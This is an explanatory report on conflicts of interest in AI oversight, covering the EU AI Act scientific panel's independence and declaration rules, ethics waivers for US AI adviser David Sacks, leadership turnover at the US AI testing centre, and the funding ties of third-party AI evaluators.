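The public is in the weakest position and may even mistake a disclosure for a recommendation. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that disclosure could make readers trust a blogger's expertise more and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. Someone who skims an AI safety report might similarly take "the author advises three AI companies" as a sign of expertise.

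Public disclosure can be valuable even if most readers ignore it. It may discourage experts from accepting avoidable conflicts, and it gives journalists and researchers information to investigate. Much of the research on FDA votes, for example, relied on interests that the agency had made public. These experiments therefore don't rule out that Open Philanthropy lost something by ending its public disclosures.

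### From students to expert panels

The coin experiment differs too much from an AI panel for its exact figures to apply. The students were anonymous, the stakes were a few dollars, and each estimator had one adviser at a time and a brief look at the jar. Panel members can question one another, read the evidence themselves and ask for more. They also have reputations to protect. Cain thinks disclosure could work well for people with long experience of biased advice, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies, because they may know how much to discount it.

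Deck and Tracy ran a later version of the coin experiment in which advisers had to worry about their reputations. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Evaluators competing for a company's business are a poor example of this, because the company may prefer the one who is easiest to please.

Some experiments have had more encouraging results, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is usually harder to spot. A similar objection applies to the coin experiment, because its advisers knew they would earn more by exaggerating. An AI evaluator with friends at a company may sincerely find its safety evidence convincing. Moral licence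 might matter less in her case because she would have no lie to excuse, but her colleagues would find it even harder to tell how much her friendships had affected her.

The journal trial is the most similar of these studies to an expert panel, and its result is discouraging for a panel that only circulates its members' declarations. The panel could also attach an instruction to each declaration. For example, it could require a member without the declared tie to check the relevant test results and write a separate assessment before the discussion starts.

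## The EU's scientific panel on AI

The European Commission publishes declarations of interests from the experts on its scientific panel on AI, and can exclude an expert from particular tasks. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

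### What the panel can do

Most of the panel's work concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The panel mainly advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sets out the panel's tasks, which include advising on which models carry "systemic risk", a legal category for models that could cause large-scale harm, and helping to develop tests of what models can do. Providers of models in that category have extra duties, so the panel's advice can cost a company money.

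The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members (31 of 60). The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. The rapporteur, the member leading the task, needs the backing of a third of the members (20) to make this request. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and it can close an alert or refuse a request.

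On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI systems that improve themselves. The companies that develop the most advanced models have a lot at stake in such discussions.

Both thresholds depend on the size of the panel, not on how many members vote. If only 40 members vote on an alert, more than three-quarters of them have to support it. The regulation does not specify whether a recused member still counts towards the 60. The panel's rules of procedure should settle this, since they must cover voting and independence. The panel's secretariat must publish those rules, but the European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention any. The rules may also allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects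 by a deadline. They would then need to make clear that a recused member's silence does not count as support.

### Three people for each task

The Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task, after consulting the panel's chair. If a provider hands over confidential documents at the panel's request, only these three can read them. The other 57 members may have to vote without seeing some of the evidence, so a conflict of interest on the drafting team could do much more damage than one biased vote out of 60.

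The Commission must consider possible conflicts when it chooses the team. It can also hire a panel member to evaluate a model. It must then check whether this work could affect her impartiality in her current panel tasks and, if so, reassign those tasks. Otherwise she might advise on whether her own tests were good enough.

The AI Office and the Commission's research service jointly run the secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts. The secretariat's officials are not panel members, so they don't have to judge close colleagues, as the IPCC's leaders do. But the AI Office also receives the panel's advice and can dismiss members who break the independence rules. If it disliked a member's opinions, it could judge her interests unusually strictly. There is no evidence that this has happened, and it would be harder if the office had to publish its reasons for excluding anyone.

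### Who counts as independent

Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including both OpenAI and a company that sells software for sorting job applications. Under the regulation, members can't be employed by a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their term.

The Commission originally proposed that experts could not have "financial or other interests" in a provider. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, quoted this draft in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The final regulation has no such ban, so owning shares in an AI company does not automatically disqualify an expert. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) points out that the regulation also does not expressly treat work for think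 tanks or copyright holders as compromising.

The rule on contracts could cover anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since they have a contract with a provider, and people who have left an AI company, since they often remain bound by a confidentiality agreement. The regulation allows some judgment, because it refers to contracts that "could affect" a member's independence. The Commission left those words out of its call for applicants, though it presumably did not mean to reject every ChatGPT subscriber. A former employee's promise not to criticize the company would be more serious, since it might restrict what she could tell the panel about the company's models.

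It is less clear whether the rule applies to staff of third-party evaluators. Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator to test its next model, and one of the evaluator's employees sits on the panel. Her contract is with the evaluator, not the company, so the rule, read literally, does not exclude her. Members also serve in a personal capacity, which supports the literal reading.

The AI Act requires independence from "any provider", and someone whose salary partly depends on a provider's fees is arguably not independent of it. The argument is stronger for an evaluator's chief executive, who may have negotiated the contract, than for a junior researcher working on something else. In the online discussion *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a commenter who encouraged people to apply thought that members could continue their own research as long as it was not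 for providers of general-purpose models. On that view, the work a member does would matter more than who signed the contract.

Neither the regulation nor the call addresses whether staff of evaluators paid by AI companies can join the panel. The Commission could let them join but recuse them from matters involving their employer's clients. This would work for an evaluator with one client, but if the evaluator tests models for most of the leading companies, its employee would have to miss many of the discussions where the panel needs her. Evaluators also vary in how much they depend on such contracts, and some rely mainly on donations.

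### The declaration form

All applicants had to complete a declaration of interests, and the Commission rejected incomplete forms. The form defines a conflict as any interest that may compromise a person's independence, or that others could reasonably think compromises it. This definition therefore covers many of the ties that US agencies treat separately as appearance issues.

| Question | What applicants must declare | Period |
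|---|---|---|
| 1. Work | Jobs, consulting, legal representation and unpaid posts | Past five years |
| 2. Decision-making | Taking part in an organisation's decisions, or voting on its scientific advisory body | Past five years |
| 3. Research support | Grants, fellowships, sponsorship and non-monetary support, including support for their research organisation | Past five years |
| 4. Investments | More than €10,000 in one company, or at least 5 per cent of its voting rights | Current |
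| 5. Intellectual property | Patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
| 6. Public positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation, and posts in which they represented interests or defended an opinion | Past five years |
| 7. Close family | Any interests that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence | No fixed period |
| 8. Other information | Anything else that could seem to undermine it | No fixed period |

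The first three questions cover any organisation with an interest in the panel's field, including non-profits. An applicant with a grant from Coefficient Giving would therefore have to declare it, although the funder is not a provider. Researchers must also declare support for the research organisation they belong to. If that means a whole university, many professors will have to answer yes because of company grants to other departments, and the description of the grant will be much more useful than the answer itself.

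An evaluator's fees for testing a model might not count as research support, but free access to an unreleased model probably would, because the question includes non-monetary support. An employee of the evaluator could mention the fees under question 8, but only if she decided that they might seem to undermine her independence.

The investment threshold applies to each company separately, so someone with €9,000 in each of twelve AI companies would hold €108,000 in AI shares and have nothing to declare under question 4. The question also doesn't cover shares an applicant has already sold, even if they sold them the day before answering. There is no guidance on how to value stock options or shares in private companies, which are common forms of pay at AI companies.

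Question 6 partly concerns bias. Former campaigners for stricter AI laws and former lobbyists against them would both have to declare those posts. The Commission can balance such people against one another, as the IPCC tries to do with its authors.

The form defines "close family" as a spouse or registered partner, parents, and children, including the spouse's own children. It leaves out siblings, unregistered partners, housemates and close friends. These ties fall under question 8, so the applicant has to decide whether they matter. An applicant must consider a registered partner's job under question 7, but might never think of mentioning the job of an unregistered partner they have lived with for ten years.

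Unlike the FDA, the AI Office also looks for conflicts by checking applications against public information, such as publications, though this will rarely reveal a friendship.

### What happens to a declared interest

Commission officials decide whether a declared interest creates a conflict for the panel's work. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint her with restrictions. They might keep her out of certain meetings, stop her from drafting certain opinions, or require her to abstain from the discussion or vote on particular items.

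For example, a professor whose laboratory receives a large grant from Google could join the panel but stay out of its work on Gemini. If she later took a consulting job at Google, she would have to update her form, and the Commission could dismiss her and appoint someone from its reserve list. The regulation does not provide for waivers, so a provider's employee can't join even if she has rare knowledge.

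The public can read every panel member's declaration, but the Commission doesn't have to publish what it decided about each interest. People might learn about the professor's grant without learning whether she leaves the room when the panel discusses Gemini. The FDA does nearly the opposite, publishing its waivers but not its advisers' forms. Publishing both the interests and the decisions would be better, and a sentence about each restriction would often be enough.

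The declarations can also include information about members' relatives, and members must tell those relatives that the Commission will publish it. To protect the relatives' privacy, the Commission asks search engines not to list the forms and keeps the personal data only for the panel's term. This is a reasonable compromise for families, but researchers who later want to compare members' interests with their advice will need to save copies before the term ends.

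### Who is on the panel

According to the European Commission, most of the panel's members work in academia, and the others come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

At least four members have founded or worked for third-party evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, where Charlotte Stix has also worked. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. At least two other members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, are former OpenAI employees. The panel also includes people from AI safety non-profits, such as Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS 2026), and Yoshua Bengio of LawZero, who also sits on the UN's AI panel.

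The Commission's page links to a single document with all the biographies and declarations. The page gives no totals for how many members declared shares or company grants, or how many face restrictions. The Commission already has this information and could add it to the page without naming anyone.

Many members also know one another through work. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. According to the University of Cambridge, five are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has announced three members. These groups may overlap.

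The form has no specific question about co-authors, but co-authorship could matter because the panel helps to choose methods for testing models. A researcher who designed a test may gain recognition and funding if the AI Office adopts it, even if no provider has ever paid her. Panel members who used to work with her may also favour the test, as can happen in peer review, so the Commission should include someone from outside her circle in the team that assesses it.

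The panel's nationality rules may make it harder for one city or research group to dominate, though they can also exclude some excellent candidates. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one country. Of the 60 members, 11 have other nationalities.

### Exclude conflicts or balance them

In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the ICCL warned the Commission that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. The AI Act tells the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts of interest, but the ICCL thought this would be impossible in such an environment and wanted the Commission to eliminate them. It later proposed that any expert who declared a conflict should be ineligible. If the Commission couldn't find enough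 experts without conflicts, those with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes industry.

The ICCL was confident that Europe had plenty of suitable academics, but in the same letter it quoted a US official who said that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in several fields. If that is also true of AI, it may be hard to fill a panel of 60 academics without ignoring some of their grants.

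The ICCL's legal argument is more persuasive. The ICCL warned that providers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, and cited *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a drug company's successful challenge in March 2024. A large AI company can afford lawyers to read all 60 declarations, and the lawyers would probably look for members with ties to its competitors or to groups that campaign against it. The Commission therefore needs to take those ties as seriously as ties to the company itself.

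Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) argues that the best AI experts often have some contact with industry, such as research grants or contracts to test models. He thinks this "need not be a problem" if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. He also considers third-party evaluators essential, because they have found out what advanced models can do without working for the companies that build them.

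Zenner is right that the panel would lose valuable knowledge without evaluators, but even a balanced panel can produce unbalanced teams. Suppose 20 of the 60 members have ties to providers, and the Commission picks three members at random for a task. There is a 71 per cent chance that at least one has a tie, and a 26 per cent chance that at least two do. The real figures could be higher for work on the most advanced models, because the Commission picks people for their expertise, and experts on those models are more likely to have worked with providers.

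The Commission could keep the evaluators and still address much of the ICCL's concern by applying Zenner's idea to each team. For example, it could require that the rapporteur and at least one contributor have no ties to the provider in question. This may not work for a team of three if the only two specialists in a subject both have ties, but the panel could then invite outside experts to a public hearing.

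### The row over Jim Hagemann Snabe

The Commission was more lenient with another AI adviser it appointed in June 2026. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, became its Special Envoy for Industrial AI, an unpaid post that lasts until 31 March 2027. In *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission said it had assessed his outside activities to rule out conflicts of interest. He agreed to suspend his board roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses.

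Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports that 41 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its full assessment. The Commission did not consider his role at Siemens a conflict, although some lawmakers said the company had tried to weaken the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson said Snabe was there for "the other side", meaning innovation.

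Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. They wrote in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) that Snabe still owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million. He also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Nvidia and Amazon.

In August the Commission said privacy concerns prevented it from releasing documents from its assessment (Borak, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*, 2026). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September and asked the Commission to answer the campaigners (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). By November the Ombudsman also had a case on whether the appointment followed the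 rules for staff and special advisers (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026).

Snabe advises on how to get European industry to use more AI, so experience of running large companies is useful, and unlike the panel, he does not help to enforce the law. But his task also covers data centres, large language models and how innovation fits with EU legislation, all of which could affect companies he helps to run or partly owns. Suspending a board role does not reduce the value of his shares. Under the scientific panel's rules, his C3.ai holding would be several hundred times the disclosure threshold, and his position at Siemens would probably disqualify him.

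The privacy argument is weak for Snabe's shares, because the campaigners found them in public filings with the US financial regulator. The Commission could say which subjects he must avoid because of the shares without revealing anything new about his finances.

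## US officials in charge of AI policy

The US government has had disputes similar to the one over Snabe. In 2024 Paul Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers in Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing advanced models. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while he and his firm kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies. The same federal ethics law applied to both men, but they belong to rival networks. Christiano comes from the AI safety community, while Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI are turning into "a panic".

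### Christiano at the AI Safety Institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment in April 2024, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that housed the new institute. Christiano's job was to design and run tests of the most capable models. He had led a team at OpenAI that tried to make language models follow human intentions, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation project became the third-party evaluator METR. NIST published this history when it announced the appointment. Anthropic has said that, to take the job, he left the trust that helps choose its board.

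The public could therefore learn about Christiano's main professional ties almost at once from the institutions. Financial interests and recusals are harder to follow for an official in his position. When a post needs Senate confirmation, the government publishes an ethics agreement in which the nominee promises to sell assets and recuse themselves where necessary, but his post did not need confirmation.

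Christiano had left OpenAI about three years earlier, well outside the appearance rule's one-year look-back period. But he had left the Anthropic trust only four months before August 2024, when the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. The rule covers organizations that an employee has served as a trustee in the past year, although lawyers could argue about whether serving on the trust counts as serving the company. A cautious ethics official might have assigned work on Anthropic's models to a colleague until April 2025, or authorized Christiano to do it. Agencies often keep such authorizations confidential, as the FDA does, so a tie may have been dealt with even if the agency has said nothing about it publicly.

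In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if Paul Christiano was appointed to the US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

This is a complaint about bias, so the appearance rule gave no grounds for recusing him. The leadership team Raimondo announced was somewhat balanced, since it also included Rob Reich, a political philosopher, and Adam Russell, who specialised in how people and AI work together.

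It is also unclear how many people objected, since two sources could be describing a widespread revolt or a few unhappy colleagues. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, and after the announcement Ars Technica found no public sign that anyone at NIST was considering leaving. The department's silence protected its employees' privacy but left the objection unanswered in public.

### What Sacks sold and what he kept

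Sacks agreed to join the government only if he could keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he started in 2017. He became an unpaid special government employee, a status that most FDA advisers have and that requires no Senate confirmation. Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington, which is about 130 working days a year, the limit for that status. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter asking him how many days he had worked, because she and other lawmakers suspected that he had exceeded the limit.

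An adviser on AI and cryptocurrency can't recuse himself from AI and cryptocurrency. The White House instead relied on partial divestment and two waivers.

| | Cryptocurrency | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of waiver | 5 March 2025 | March or June 2025, depending on the report |
| Sold, or in the process of being sold | More than $200 million of assets, including Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana and shares in Coinbase | Stakes in companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI |
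| Kept | 20 investments, including BitGo and Lightning Labs | 449 investments with some connection to AI |

The figures cover both Sacks and Craft. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that at least $85 million of the cryptocurrency assets were Sacks's own. The counts of what he kept come from *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025), which dates both waivers to March, but *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates the AI waiver to June.

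Many of the remaining stakes were in private companies, so they were hard to sell quickly. Special government employees like Sacks also can't use the tax deferral that other officials get when they sell an asset to avoid a conflict. Divesting was therefore more expensive for him than it would have been for a full-time official, which may be a reason to offer part-time advisers the same deferral.

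The cryptocurrency waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever. These are policies that affect a whole industry, such as rules for all issuers of a type of digital currency, rather than a contract or licence for one company. David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed the waiver a month after Trump fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics.

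In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published in May, Warren pointed out that the White House had to consult the ethics office but did not have to follow its advice. She asked what the office had recommended and what Sacks's investments were worth in total. His financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not check the facts the waiver relied on. However, within ten days of the waiver, they had learned a good deal about his cryptocurrency interests from the White House.

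### The New York Times investigation

The Times published its investigation on 30 November 2025, after reporters had reviewed each investment in Sacks's filings. They found 708 technology investments and classed 449 as related to AI. The AI waiver listed only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the 449 had "AI" in their names.

Neither number is a good measure of his conflict. The Times counted companies that promoted AI products or services on their websites, a group that by 2025 included much of the software industry. But the White House's count of 11 was probably too low for someone setting long-term policy. The White House acknowledged in the waiver that many of the software companies would probably make significant use of AI in the future.

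The filings did not give the dollar value of Sacks's remaining stakes or the dates he sold the others. The dates matter because a person who sells before shaping a policy has much less to gain from it than one who sells afterwards. The White House said he had stayed out of matters affecting his interests until he sold them or received a waiver, but readers of the filings could not confirm this.

The Times then looked at policies that might have helped his investments. Sacks backed the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies with a fixed price. BitGo works with companies that issue them, and Craft owned 7.8 per cent of BitGo, a stake worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law gave BitGo "no specific benefit". This is a weak answer, because a law that expands a market can enrich an investor without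 mentioning any company. Sacks also helped arrange the sale of 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, which alarmed some White House officials. Hoffman said that none of his holdings benefited from that deal.

Sacks also had a conflict unrelated to his shares. He wanted his podcast, *All-In*, to host the July 2025 event at which Trump presented his AI plan, and the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each. Two people told the Times that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, intervened to keep the podcast from being the only host. Hoffman said that *All-In* lost money on the event and never held the private reception it had offered sponsors. The episode suggests that an alert manager can catch conflicts that a review of investments would miss.

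Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said its anecdotes did not support its headline, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. Hoffman said that Sacks's government work had cost him money and that the ethics office had decided which types of AI company he needed to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was among the technology leaders who supported Sacks. Their support is not very reassuring, because they run companies that his policies affect.

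Sacks's investments gave him one of the larger financial conflicts described here, even though he is right that the Times did not prove he gave any advice in order to make money. An investor who believes AI and cryptocurrency will do a lot of good might buy shares in both industries and also recommend light rules for them.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis (Michigan Public, 2025). She said Sacks had "basically carte blanche" to influence AI policy in ways that could greatly affect his own finances (Alabama Public Radio, 2025). She compared the waiver to a presidential pardon, since a valid waiver removes the risk of prosecution for the work it covers.

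### A small share of a large fortune

Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver and the FDA's waiver for John Kirkpatrick, the spine surgeon, used the same legal test, which was whether the interest was too small to be likely to affect the holder's work. Kirkpatrick's shares were worth at most $50,000 and made up less than 5 per cent of his investments. Sacks's remaining stakes in private cryptocurrency companies made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments, including about 2.5 per cent in BitGo and 1.1 per cent in Lightning Labs.

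By this measure Sacks had a smaller conflict than Kirkpatrick, but in dollars his was almost certainly much larger. Sacks's total wealth is not public, but as an illustration, 3.8 per cent of $500 million is $19 million, or 380 times the upper limit of Kirkpatrick's holding. A percentage test can therefore greatly favour the rich.

The two men also had very different amounts of influence. Kirkpatrick had one vote on one drug, at a public meeting where other specialists could contradict him, and the FDA made the final decision. A financial interest that makes one committee member 10 percentage points more likely to favour a product adds only a tenth of a vote on average. The same effect on a single adviser whom the president always follows changes one decision in ten.

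Sacks did not decide everything himself. Congress passed the GENIUS Act, Trump approved the chip sales, and Nvidia said its main contact on exports was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But Sacks gave much of his advice in private meetings, which we know about mainly from attendees who spoke to reporters.

The law allows a presidential adviser to be treated differently from a committee member. The Office of Government Ethics tells agencies to consider the importance of a person's role and how much discretion they have, as well as the size of the interest. On that basis, an adviser who shapes policy for a whole industry should be allowed a far smaller stake than a surgeon with one vote on a committee. The White House could have limited the damage by publishing the values and sale dates of Sacks's investments, and by having an official without such investments write separate advice on measures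 like the GENIUS Act. Full divestment would have been cleaner, but Sacks might then have declined the job.

### Sacks since 2026

Sacks left his post as AI and cryptocurrency adviser in March 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, but he stayed involved in AI policy. In June, when he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, he publicly welcomed a change to Trump's new order on AI and cybersecurity that cut a voluntary government review of advanced models from 90 days to 30. He called the change a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

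The council suits someone with his investments better, because its job is to advise and other members can disagree with him. But Trump has since asked it for a report on AI risks, and a co-chair can influence which risks the report emphasizes. Publishing a list of the members' AI holdings with the report would help readers.

Craft also has links to political campaigning on AI. In November, Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that Craft's president and its chief operating officer were two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI "red tape". This does not show that Sacks directs the group, since his colleagues may support a cause without his involvement. The ethics rules on investments might not reveal such a connection, because it involves political activity rather than a shareholding.

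### Turnover at the institute

The Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, keeping it within NIST. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, but removed him after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was then in conflict. The department explained only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

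Burns had just left Anthropic, so he would have had a real conflict of interest as director. The appearance rule would normally have barred him from work on the company's models for a year unless the department authorized him to take part, and he would have had to deal with any shares he held. This would have seriously limited his role at a small centre whose main job is to test models from a few companies. But if the administration removed Burns because of his ties to Anthropic, it treated a past job more strictly than the hundreds of current investments it had let Sacks keep. Different officials made the two decisions, which may explain some of the inconsistency. A published reason would have helped outsiders tell whether the department was managing a conflict of interest or punishing a company it disliked.

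His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its findings. Officials had told it in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Trump's order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In the autumn, its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Some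 critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Political control differs from a personal conflict of interest, but the lack of reports makes both harder to detect. The public can currently examine only the director's career. If the centre published its test results, outside researchers could also check whether a director with ties to one company had been lenient with that company's models.

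In October 2026 Trump chose four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of them, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. He joined the government in July 2025, so the appearance rule's one-year look-back no longer covers his old job, though the criminal law would still cover any stake he kept. Sharing the leadership among four people at least makes recusal practical, because the other three can carry on if Kupor has to recuse himself.

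## Evaluators and trustees who check AI companies

The US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders now learn about the risks of the most advanced models mainly from the companies and from a few non-profits to which the companies give access. Those non-profits need money, access to unreleased models and staff who understand them, and AI companies and their shareholders can supply all three. Anthropic also has a trust that elects most of its directors, and the trustees have ties of their own.

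### Who pays the evaluators

METR, which began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, tests whether AI models could do serious harm on their own. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office. It also shared a grant with the research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

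METR uses AI companies' models for free, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided access and tokens, the units of text that companies normally charge for. It uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has cited free access as one of its conflicting incentives. She also cited its openness to gifts from AI company employees, provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR is no longer open to such gifts.

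Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they try to cause harm, depends much more on one donor. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million, more than 12 times its 2024 spending. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The grant probably made it easier for Redwood to criticize OpenAI, because Redwood did not need OpenAI's money, but the grant could make it more awkward to criticize Coefficient Giving's other grantees.

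Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds tests of what models can do, also relies heavily on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $34.6 million in donations from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive people, received start-up money from the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy.

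Evaluators also recruit from the same small pool as the companies. Barnes used to work at OpenAI. Coefficient Giving describes a training programme with about 100 scholars a year whose alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Evaluators may therefore have trained with the people whose work they test.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone they audited, for example, would generally have a conflict. METR could keep staff with such ties off a particular review, as a good accounting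 firm would. Gyges thinks the ties are too widespread for that, but this is hard to judge without knowing how many staff have them.

### Tracing one funder's grants

The newsletter Inside the Black Box traced these connections in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 investigation of the groups that evaluate Anthropic and its competitors. It estimated that Coefficient Giving had directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all the funding it could track. It also pointed to Karnofsky's marriage and his job at Anthropic.

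The newsletter found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant, but claimed that no mechanism existed to prevent this. That claim is too strong, because Karnofsky had left the funder, Coefficient Giving, about nine months before he joined Anthropic, and the funder has recusal rules. The newsletter is also careless with its main number, $336 million, which it later presents as the funder's total for all causes since 2011, although the funder has directed about $7 billion since 2014.

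The newsletter's example of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, is more convincing. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round and observes its board meetings. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on the rating method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also cut the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so it does not appear to be simply favouring Anthropic. Still, the newsletter found no published conflict-of-interest policy, and readers of the ranking would want to know that SaferAI's main funder had invested in Anthropic.

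METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR then looked for donors outside that network. According to the newsletter, METR still depends on AI companies because they can refuse to let it test their unreleased models. An evaluator with no financial conflict may therefore still hesitate to publish a harsh finding.

### What evaluators' policies cover

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, publishes more detailed rules in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It recuses anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse, an unmarried partner or a dependent count too. Staff must also report other potential conflicts,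 which Transluce can handle by recusal or closer supervision.

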